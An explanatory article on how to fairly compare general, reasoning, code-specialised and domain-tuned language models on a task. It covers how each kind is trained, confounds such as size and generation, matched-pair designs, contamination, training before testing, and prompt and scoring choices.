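# Comparing general-purpose, reasoning, code-specialised and domain-tuned language models on one task

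## The four kinds of model and how each is made

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers offer many models at very different prices, so anyone who wants one for a particular job, such as grading essays or finding mistakes in contracts, has to choose. A common way to choose is to give several models the same test and see which does best. Such a test is called a benchmark. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers.

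Developers train a general-purpose model for a wide range of tasks. A code-specialised model has extra training on program code, usually on top of a general model. A domain-tuned model has extra training on text or tasks from one field, such as medicine, law or finance. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, either because its developer trained it to do so every time or because the user has switched on a mode that makes it do so. One model can belong to more than one of these kinds.

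### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. An "8B" model has eight billion of them. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token.

Most developers keep the details of this process private, but *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage for two models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both belong to the Apertus family, developed by the Swiss institutions ETH Zürich, EPFL and CSCS.

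Pretraining is the longest stage. At each position in a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. Apertus 1.0 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining on roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, this time including images and audio.

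Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If given a question, it may write an answer or more questions in the same style, because both patterns occur in the documents it was trained on.

Instruction tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the data are now example conversations, and it is normally trained to predict only the assistant's side. Apertus was trained on about 3.7 million text examples at this stage, plus image and speech data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For Apertus, a mathematics answer was rewarded only if it matched the known result, and code only if it passed every test. In a further stage, a second language model judged several answers to the same prompt, and training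 made Apertus more likely to produce the better ones.

The developer can save the weights after each stage. A specific released set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a model's name does not always identify one. Apertus 1.5 8B, for example, exists as five checkpoints, from the base model to the final release. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check (such as a required word count), it scored 80.2 after instruction tuning, 85.8 after reinforcement learning and 89.6 after preference training. A table that gives only the model's name would not show this difference of more than nine points.

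Extra training can also take abilities away. After instruction tuning on conversations of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8B model's score on a test of handling very long texts fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts held up. Xu and colleagues had to add a separate training stage to deal with the loss. Training a general model further on code or medical text carries the same kind of risk.

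### How developers specialise a model

Developers usually make a code-specialised model by continuing the pretraining of a general model on data that is mostly program code. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2 in this way. The training objective stays the same and only the data change. Developers may then add instruction tuning on programming tasks, reinforcement learning, or both. Code is convenient for reinforcement learning because answers can be checked by running the program, without a human marker. The finished model answers in the same way as a general one.

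Domain tuning follows the same pattern, with journal articles, court judgments or company filings in place of code. Some developers continue pretraining on a field's documents, which mainly adds knowledge and vocabulary. Others only run instruction tuning on the field's typical tasks, which takes far less compute and mainly teaches the expected form of an answer. A model listed as "medical" or "legal" in a study may have been made by either method.

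Small specialised models like these are still appearing. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) presents Polyglot-DC, a family of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At each size, four models share one design and differ only in their weights. One drafts text for a larger model to verify, one screens messages for safety, one operates tools, and one answers financial questions. The developers made them by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), followed by training on each job. They specialised the models for speed, because in these jobs a person or a program waits for every token. In the developers' own tests, the 4-billion-parameter financial model beat seven open models of similar size on nine of ten benchmarks.

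Reasoning models differ from the other kinds in how they answer. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). The recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes any amount of intermediate text and then a final answer, which a program checks. If the answer is right, training raises the probability of the whole sequence, including the intermediate steps. Nobody has to write out the steps for the model to copy.

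Many developers nonetheless start with written examples. The Apertus team took reasoning traces from public datasets and other models. For prompts with checkable answers, it included a trace only if an ordinary version of the 8B model had failed the prompt in all eight attempts. The team was cautious because of trial runs with reasoning switched on, in which training on traces raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points. The drop occurred mostly because about a quarter of the traces broke down into repetition.

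Reasoning models write visibly different text from ordinary instruction-tuned models. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared the two, pairing models from the same family where possible, and used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55% of responses, depending on the benchmark, against 3 to 15% for the others. They expressed doubt in 25 to 85%, against 4 to 28%. However, the behaviours that were more common in reasoning models were not the ones most closely associated with correct answers. Confidence that matched the strength of the argument was one of the best signs of a correct answer, but it was about equally common in both groups. The result for confidence deserves some caution because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling, which may have affected its labels for whether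 confidence was justified. The counts of self-correction are less likely to be affected.

Users of commercial models often see none of this text. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning tokens, but they still take up room in the context window, and OpenAI charges for them. A single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens.

### Where the kinds run together

Apertus 1.5 is a general-purpose model by the definitions above, but in the last main stage of its pretraining, the share of code in the text data rose from about 7% to 21%, and the share of mathematics from about 8% to 20%. About 7% of its text examples for instruction tuning are medical, and its reinforcement learning included 1,600 legal exam questions. "Code-specialised" and "domain-tuned" therefore mean that a model was trained on more of the kinds of data that general-purpose models also receive, and developers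 rarely publish the amounts.

The line between reasoning and direct answering has blurred in another way, because developers now put both behaviours into one checkpoint. In Apertus, reasoning is a flag that the user sets with each request. It is off by default, and switching it on lifts the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different route to the same end. The developers first trained a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model separately, then averaged their parameters:

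θ = λ · θ(reasoning) + (1 − λ) · θ(instruct)

They set λ high so that the blend kept most of the reasoning model's ability. They then trained the blend on prompts, each paired with both a direct answer and a reasoned one, to keep its two modes separate.

OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, with values that run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max". The available values and the default depend on the model, and a researcher who leaves the setting alone is often testing "medium". Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, which makes between fifteen and eighteen configurations under one name. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a newer line-up in which GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

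Researchers have begun to count configurations for this reason. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how models handle individual characters, covers eight models in eleven configurations. One of the eleven is a "non-thinking" DeepSeek-R1 that in fact still reasons, since the setting merely stops the software from accounting for the reasoning text. The study reports that configuration separately; a hastier one might have entered it as a model that answers directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which concerns models that also take images, likewise includes runs of switchable models with thinking turned off. Among recent models, at least five arrangements exist side by side:

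| How the model offers reasoning | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, effort adjustable | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
| Effort adjustable down to none | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI |
| One checkpoint, on or off | Apertus 1.5, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B | Xu and colleagues; *SyntaxBench* |
| One checkpoint, always on | DeepSeek-R1-32B | *SyntaxBench* |
| Separate reasoning and instruct checkpoints | Qwen3-4B | Nyandwi and colleagues |

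OpenAI has also folded its separate code line into its main one. Early in 2026 it had a coding specialist, GPT-5.3-Codex, but no general reasoning model numbered 5.3 (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*). GPT-5.4, released in March, incorporated the specialist's coding abilities, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new releases, observed that the general model beat the specialist on all the relevant benchmarks and wondered whether the Codex line had been "merged into main". The GPT-6 line-up supports this idea, since its four models differ in price, speed and capability, and none of them is a code model.

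Separate checkpoints remain mainly among models whose weights anyone can download, such as Qwen3-4B, and among small models for narrow jobs, such as Polyglot-DC. A study of OpenAI's newest models in late 2026 could not compare a code model with a general one, or compare GPT-6.2 Astra with and without reasoning.

### A model and a product built on one

People mostly use models through products, which add their own standing instructions, tools, search function and choice of settings. The names are also confusing. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Codex, ChatGPT Work and the programming interface as places where the same two models run, but a few months earlier "Codex" was also part of a model's name. GPT-5.4 appeared in ChatGPT as "GPT-5.4 Thinking". Some hosting companies list the reasoning mode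 of Apertus as a separate service, so one set of weights can fill two rows of a results table.

The distinction matters most for products aimed at one profession, because such a product may contain no domain-tuned model. A common design combines a general model with retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software searches a collection of statutes, guidelines or company files and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The model gets no extra training, so its weights are the same ones that every other customer uses. Makers of specialist software do look to general models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, reports on early tests of that model on complex legal tasks. A score for a legal or clinical product measures the whole system, and a poor search function can lower it as easily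 as a weak model can.

### The typical comparison

Most published comparisons follow the same plan. The researchers choose several models, often ones that are free or already familiar. They choose a task, write one prompt for it, and run every model once. They give each model a single score, usually the percentage of items it answered correctly, and rank the scores in a table. They then explain the ranking by the kinds of model and advise readers which kind to use.

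The weak point is the step from the ranking to the explanation. Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta (2025), in *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models*, cast their net wider than most, with six benchmarks of language, knowledge and mathematics and a further test of explaining code. They report that CodeLlama-34B came out ahead of the general models on nearly all of them, and they suggest that training on code improves reasoning in general. But the general models they scored had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-34B has 34 billion. Within each group, Das and colleagues themselves put much of the difference between models down to size. Across the groups they credit the code. (They also count a small reasoning model as general-purpose, though they had no scores for it on the six benchmarks.)

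The paper's list allowed a fairer comparison. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, and the list includes both at 13 billion parameters. Comparing those two would have removed the difference in size, although the Code Llama version may also have had its own instruction tuning. A reader who follows the paper's advice might choose a code model for work that involves no code, when a larger general model would have done as well or better.

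## Deciding what the comparison must show and choosing the models

A firm that wants a model to write its database queries needs to know which of the systems it could use does the job best, which is a selection question. A researcher may instead ask a causal question, such as whether training on code makes a model better at writing queries when all else is equal. Studies often use one test to answer both, as Das and colleagues did when they compared CodeLlama-34B with smaller general models. Their scores give some guidance to someone who can use only the models they tested, but cannot show what the code training contributed, because CodeLlama-34B was also larger.

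The two questions call for different models. For a selection question, the list should be current and include every system the user could realistically adopt, given the budget and any rules about where data may go. Each system should run with the settings and prompts that suit it best. If the user would leave a model's reasoning on, turning it off to make the comparison fairer would produce results that don't reflect how the model would be used. A causal question needs matched pairs of checkpoints that differ, as far as anyone knows, only in the property under test. Neither checkpoint has to be new or even good. A researcher can learn more about code training from a 2024 pair with a well-documented history than from two of today's leading models whose developers publish little.

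Carro, Burnell and colleagues put the choice of goal first in *PREP-Eval*, their protocol for planning AI evaluations, because different goals may need different methods. They complain that many evaluators decide what to measure without saying what the measurement is for. They also ask evaluators to file the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data. That record would reveal whether a team had switched from a selection question to a causal claim after seeing the scores.

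### What a gap between two scores contains

When model A and model B take the same test, the gap between their scores can be written as a sum:

score(A) − score(B) = size + generation + training data + reasoning mode + specialisation + noise

Each term is the number of points that one difference between the models adds to A's lead, and is negative if the difference favours B. Generation covers whatever developers improve from one release to the next, such as cleaner data or better reinforcement learning. Training data covers other differences in what the two models learned from, except the specialised material. Noise is the effect of chance, such as which items the benchmark happens to include.

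The gap measures specialisation, apart from noise, only when the size, generation, data and reasoning terms add up to zero. In a matched pair, each term is zero. The terms can also cancel by accident, for example when one model is larger and the other newer, but nobody could tell that from the scores.

A model's generation alone can have a large effect on its scores. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) compares two general models of the same nominal size, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and its successor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one set of tests, the mathematics score rose from 38.3 to 56.9 and the coding score from 43.0 to 48.4. In another set, the knowledge score barely changed (65.95 and 65.77), so the effect also depends on the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found that generation also mattered in emotional-support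 conversations, which other language models scored from 1 to 10. Among 15 Qwen models, generation predicted the scores better than parameter count did (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.57). At around 30 billion parameters, the gain across generations was about three points.

Training data matters too. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of 92 open base models. Compared with using only model size and number of training tokens, adding details of architecture and data cut the prediction error by roughly 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

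An invented example shows how the terms can mislead. Suppose the firm tests an older 7-billion-parameter code model and a newer 30-billion-parameter general model on its queries. The code model gets 58% right and the general model 66%. Suppose also that we somehow know the true terms: the code model loses 9 points because it is smaller, loses 6 because it is older, and gains 7 from its code training. All other terms are zero.

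58 − 66 = −9 (size) − 6 (generation) + 7 (specialisation) = −8

Anyone who reads the 8-point deficit as the effect of code training will conclude that the training hurts performance, when it actually helps. The firm can still rely on the ranking, because it doesn't need to know why the general model scored higher. If it can afford either model, it should use the general one.

To find the 7 points, a researcher would add a general model of the same size and generation as the code model. This general model would score 51%. The result would also be useful to the firm. If the terms are additive, a newer 30-billion-parameter code model would score about 73%, so the firm should check whether one exists before settling on a list.

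In practice, the terms don't always simply add. For instance, if reasoning helps a large model more than a small one, no single number describes the contribution of reasoning. The sum is most useful as a checklist of what else could explain a gap.

### Designs for the causal question

The designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest, but only roughly, because some can isolate only one property. For example, turning a model's reasoning on and off doesn't show the effect of code training.

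The open ranking is the typical comparison from the previous section. For example, *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested 35 models on 201 Japanese riddles, and the 19 reasoning models averaged about 19% while the 16 others averaged about 9%. But newer models also did better, and reasoning models are mostly recent, so some of the difference is probably due to model generation. Testing many models makes the averages steadier but does not remove this problem. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, lists entangled modelling choices and unequal training data among the standard confounds in model comparisons, and recommends designs that isolate one factor.

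Statistical adjustment can help an open ranking a little. Liu and colleagues' predictor is one form of it, but they describe their results as observational because existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions". To check two of their findings about data, they trained small models of 460 million parameters and varied only the data mixture. The results largely agreed with the predictions. Few people who compare finished models can afford to do this at a useful size. The other designs are attempts to approximate such a controlled experiment with already released models.

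A matched pair is the simplest of these. Examples include the Qwen2.5 code models and their general counterparts, and some medical models and the general models they were built on. *Medmarks* (2026), a large suite of medical benchmarks, contains several pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models from the same family. The reasoning model usually had the higher win rate, but in the Ministral family it did worse on almost every dataset. The Medmarks team could not tell why. Possible causes included forgetting during the extra training, too little of that training, and very different data for the two models. Even a good pair therefore shows only the combined effect of all the changes between the two checkpoints. One pair is also weak evidence about other families, which is a reason to test several.

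A researcher can test the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in one checkpoint, which holds size, generation and training data fixed. Huang and colleagues retracted a finding after doing this. They had scored models on knowing when not to give advice, and three reasoning models scored about two points or more below models that answered directly. An earlier version of the paper concluded that reasoning training damages this restraint. But one of the comparisons was between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which is almost a year newer. The team then switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, using about 26 conversations for most of them. No model got significantly worse with reasoning on, and three got better. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57.

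Someone choosing between o3 and GPT-5.4 for a support line should still prefer GPT-5.4 on this measure. The retraction concerns only the cause.

However, I don't think the switch test shows that reasoning training does no harm. *On* and *off* share the same weights, so any harm the training did to those weights would lower both scores equally. One of the original comparisons was between two GLM models that are at least the same size (9 billion parameters), and it showed the largest gap of the three (2.74 points).

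The switch also has to turn reasoning on and off within the same set of weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) leaves OLMo 3.1 out of its on-off comparison because that model's Think and Instruct versions have separate weights. Other settings can change along with the switch. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), GLM-5.3 rose from 81.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 93.5% at a higher one, but the higher-effort runs also had a larger output budget and different sampling settings. The paper acknowledges that the 12-point gain reflects all three changes.

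A size ladder tests several sizes of model from one family and generation to isolate the effect of size, as the switch does for reasoning. However, the training recipe may also differ between sizes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that Qwen3's developers distilled the models of up to 14 billion parameters from larger ones, but put the 32-billion-parameter model through the full training process.

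The strongest design for studying specialisation compares several variants of one base model. If the code variant improves and the mathematics variant gets worse, extra training alone cannot explain the difference. The design works best when the developer publishes what went into each variant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suitable family, which has several variants of one base model and makes its data and intermediate checkpoints public.

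### Eight variants of Qwen2.5-7B

Zhang, Bi and Guo (2025) applied this design to search in *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Zhang and colleagues gave all eight models identical prompts asking for one word to represent a text. The embedding was the model's internal state at the point where that word would begin.

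The team tested them on six collections of text and ten of code. The scores below are averages of NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 is a traditional method that matches words without a language model.

| Variant | Text search | Code search |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.345 | 0.196 |
| General, instruction-tuned | 0.322 | 0.174 |
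| Code | 0.376 | 0.299 |
| Code, instruction-tuned | 0.390 | 0.314 |
| Mathematics | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| Mathematics, instruction-tuned | 0.277 | 0.206 |
| Reasoning (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) | 0.283 | 0.177 |
| Vision, instruction-tuned | 0.383 | 0.404 |
| BM25 | 0.415 | 0.298 |

Code training helped with both code and text search, while mathematics training hurt both compared with the base model. The vision variant, which also accepts images, had the best average on code, although the code variants clearly beat it on database queries. On text, the old word-matching method beat all eight models. Instruction tuning lowered the general model's scores but raised those of the code and mathematics models, so the effects of instruction tuning and specialisation do not simply add.

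Zhang and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning conflicts with matching texts by their overall meaning. The amount and mixture of training may also matter. The code variant was trained on over 5.5 trillion extra tokens, including some ordinary text, and the mathematics variant on a little over 1 trillion.

Most of the differences disappeared once the team trained every variant for search on about 500,000 queries. On the main test set, the variants' scores, based on the rank of the first relevant passage, then ranged only from 0.413 to 0.423. The mathematics and reasoning variants remained slightly but significantly behind the base model. The choice of starting variant therefore matters much less to a developer who plans such training.

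Zhang and colleagues also conclude that long reasoning harms retrieval, but this is their weakest finding. The reasoning variant never wrote out any reasoning, because the method takes the embedding before the model generates any text. They say this may explain the poor scores, but that testing it would have taken too much computing time.

A second problem, which they do not mention, is that they compare the reasoning variant with the general base model rather than with its parent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the variant, gives that parent as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before the search training, the reasoning variant scored higher than this parent, with 0.283 against 0.253 on text and 0.177 against 0.157 on code. The apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from the parent's mathematics training. Anyone who builds a matched pair should look up each checkpoint's parent, since the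 name can be misleading.

### Why closed models answer only the selection question

That check was possible because DeepSeek published the parent's name. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, usually disclose neither size nor training data. The results table in *DeepSeek-R1* gives parameter counts for DeepSeek's models and leaves the entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 blank. Liu and colleagues had to exclude every model without a public parameter count and token count.

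Without those facts, a researcher can't match two closed models or adjust for the differences between them. A "mini" model is presumably smaller than the full-sized version, but outsiders don't know by how much, or whether the two were trained on the same data. A buyer doesn't need to know this, because they can test both models on the task and use the better one.

The reasoning switch, which Huang and colleagues used on several closed models, is a partial exception. It can show how turning reasoning on changes one product's answers, but not what the reasoning training did, because that would require the model from before the training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) points out that Claude with thinking off is still not the base model, which Anthropic does not release.

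## Setting the test, the scoring rule and the running conditions

Once the firm that wants database queries has a list of models, it has to choose the test items, the scoring rule and the settings for each run. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first, so the firm should make them before it sees any scores.

### What the test measures

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect that ability and little else. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before choosing a benchmark, and to read some of the items by hand. The firm's construct might be "writing a query that returns the right rows from our sales database". Scoring queries by how closely they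 resemble a reference query would measure something else, since two queries can look different and return the same rows.

Even well-known benchmarks can measure more than knowledge of their subject. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions that many developers use to test knowledge. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports results for 56 base models on MMLU in two formats. In the usual format, the model sees four options and picks one. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation. Models trained after November 2023 beat older models by about 7 points in the usual format, after adjusting for the computing power used in pretraining. In the cloze format, the difference was under 1 point and not statistically significant, so there was little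 sign that the newer models knew more.

The firm's best test items are real requests from its own staff, with their odd column names and vague wording. It has no use for a model's skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

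The items also need the right difficulty. If the firm collects 200 requests, and every candidate handles 180 of them and fails another 10, only the remaining 10 can separate the models, and luck could easily decide the order. A test can also be too hard. In the MMLU experiment, every model in an older family called Pythia did no better than guessing, so the scores didn't show whether the larger ones were any better. Trying a few dozen items on the strongest and weakest candidates will usually reveal either problem with little effort.

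### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, lists several ways it can happen. A model may have trained on the items, on paraphrases that a search for matching text would miss, or on another dataset built from the benchmark. Developers can also leak information without training on the items, by testing many versions of a model on the same held-back items and keeping the one that scores best.

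Specialised models may be especially likely to have seen test material during training. Public code repositories contain solutions to public coding benchmarks, and a collection of medical training questions may overlap with a medical exam. Such contamination would look like a benefit of specialisation.

A thorough check for overlap requires the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, so their best protection is to use items that no developer has seen. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on such blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The firm's own requests offer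 similar protection if they have never been online. If the items are public, the firm should turn off web search during the test, or a model may look up the answers.

### Practice on the task

A model can also gain an advantage from training on the type of task being tested, even if its training data includes none of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating, because developers have good reasons to train models on question answering or mathematics. But it makes comparisons hard to interpret when some models have had much more of this training than others.

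To measure the effect, the team fitted this equation to the models' scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. The team then trained every model on the same task data and fitted the equation again. The training data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple choice and about 600,000 problems for mathematics.

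| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after shared training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, mathematics word problems | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column was statistically significant. The last two rows also show directly how much prompt format can matter. ARC and HellaSwag showed no significant gap between newer and older models in their usual cloze format, but presenting the same questions as multiple choice produced a gap of 11 or 12 points. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because they should have helped in both formats.

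The team also created the gap deliberately by training only some copies of the older models on the task data. Those copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and training all the copies removed the lead. Part of the apparent progress between generations, or the apparent superiority of one family, may therefore come from training on the task. Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia relative to training compute, but after all three families were trained on the same task data, they followed much the same trend.

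Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 in all, and compared the rankings with those from ordinary testing. Their measure of agreement between two rankings was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

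τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The rankings after training show which model is the best starting point for further training. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use as it is. Their evidence is limited to models with no more than 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They also dropped six benchmarks on which training had gone wrong, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Dropping these may have made the method look more dependable than it is.

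*Leaderboard Incentives* gives another reason to train every model before testing it. The paper treats benchmarks as a game in which developers compete for rank. Under ordinary testing, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own. With equal tuning before the test, and under mild assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

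Suitable training data is often hard to find, however, and the choice of data affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example through reinforcement learning. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one, without using the correct answers.

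Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several reasoning models built from it. The reasoning models' published scores were 27 points higher on average, but this lead almost disappeared after the practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, stayed ahead, even though the 3,072-token limit on answers probably hurt it because it reasons at length.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains from reasoning training reflect familiarity with the task. But their method is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have given the base model some of the ability that the other models had gained earlier. Their result shows that a little extra training can close the gap, but the gap still exists for anyone who uses the models as released.

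Lack of practice can also hide a model's ability in a specialist field. On a test of diagnosing patients from their records, the same method raised the score of the general model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. A general model's low score on a clinical benchmark may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

Most buyers will never train models before testing them. For one very small model on GSM8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes. Conventional training before the test multiplied the computing required by 32, and Wang and Heckel's method multiplied it by 6.6. Many commercial models can't be trained this way. Training before testing is most useful for causal questions about open models, and for firms that intend to train whichever model they choose.

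### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

Giving every model the same prompt and settings takes little effort and is easy to repeat. It also makes it harder for the researcher to favour one model. But no prompt suits all models equally. If the firm developed its prompt while trying out one model, the wording will tend to suit that model. A code model may work best when the prompt describes the database in code, while a general model may do better with a description in words, so using the same prompt for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

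The alternative is to adjust the prompt and settings separately for each model, which researchers call elicitation. This gives a better idea of what each model can do, but it takes time and can inflate scores. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each prompt. Each score would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average about 69%. The real inflation would be smaller, because all the prompts share the same items. Still, a researcher who tries 20 prompts on a favourite model and one on its rival can make the favourite score higher even when the two are equally accurate.

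NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's principles for the running conditions include comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and getting the best performance from a model. These principles can conflict. For example, fixed prompts make models easier to compare, but tuning for each model brings out better performance.

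The international network's guide builds on the NIST draft and offers a sensible way to settle the dispute. Every model should always be scored by the same graders using the same criteria. The prompts and settings used to produce the answers can differ, depending on the purpose of the evaluation.

For a selection question, this means copying the conditions of use. If an engineer at the firm will spend two days refining the prompt for the model it buys, each serious candidate should get similar refinement. If staff will type their own requests, the firm should test all the models on unpolished requests. Reasoning effort and output caps should also match the intended use. For a causal question about a matched pair, identical prompts are usually the better starting point, but one wording isn't enough. The Princeton researchers found that AI agents often failed when somebody rephrased a request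 without changing its meaning, and they ask evaluators to test several phrasings.

When researchers do tune prompts, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out and reading the answers.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
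- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the researchers leave alone until tuning is complete and then use for the final scores.

The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they often suit model comparisons poorly. With 200 items, the evaluation set would contain only 40 to 60, so a single item would move a model's score by about 2 points. A firm choosing between two close candidates would do better to tune on 50 items and keep 150 for the comparison. If resources allow, it should run those 150 items under both a shared prompt and the tuned ones. If the same model wins both times, the dispute over conditions doesn't affect the firm's decision.

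### Other ways the set-up can change a ranking

Software normally wraps a prompt in a chat template before an instruction-tuned model receives it. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Model families use different markers, and a model may do worse with markers that were not in its training data, so using one template for every family puts most of them at a disadvantage. A fair comparison uses each model's own template, or none for a base model that never had one.

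After the model answers, a program often has to find the answer within the response. For one multiple-choice benchmark, Wang and Heckel's program looked for a letter inside a box, and if there was no box it took the first line. Without that second rule, a model that gave the right letter but forgot the box would have scored nothing. The effect of such mistakes on a score is easy to calculate:

recorded score = a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · f

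Here a is the share of items the model actually gets right, m is the share of its right answers that the scorer rejects, and f is the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts. If m and f are small and the same for every model, scoring errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. If m or f differs between models, the order can change.

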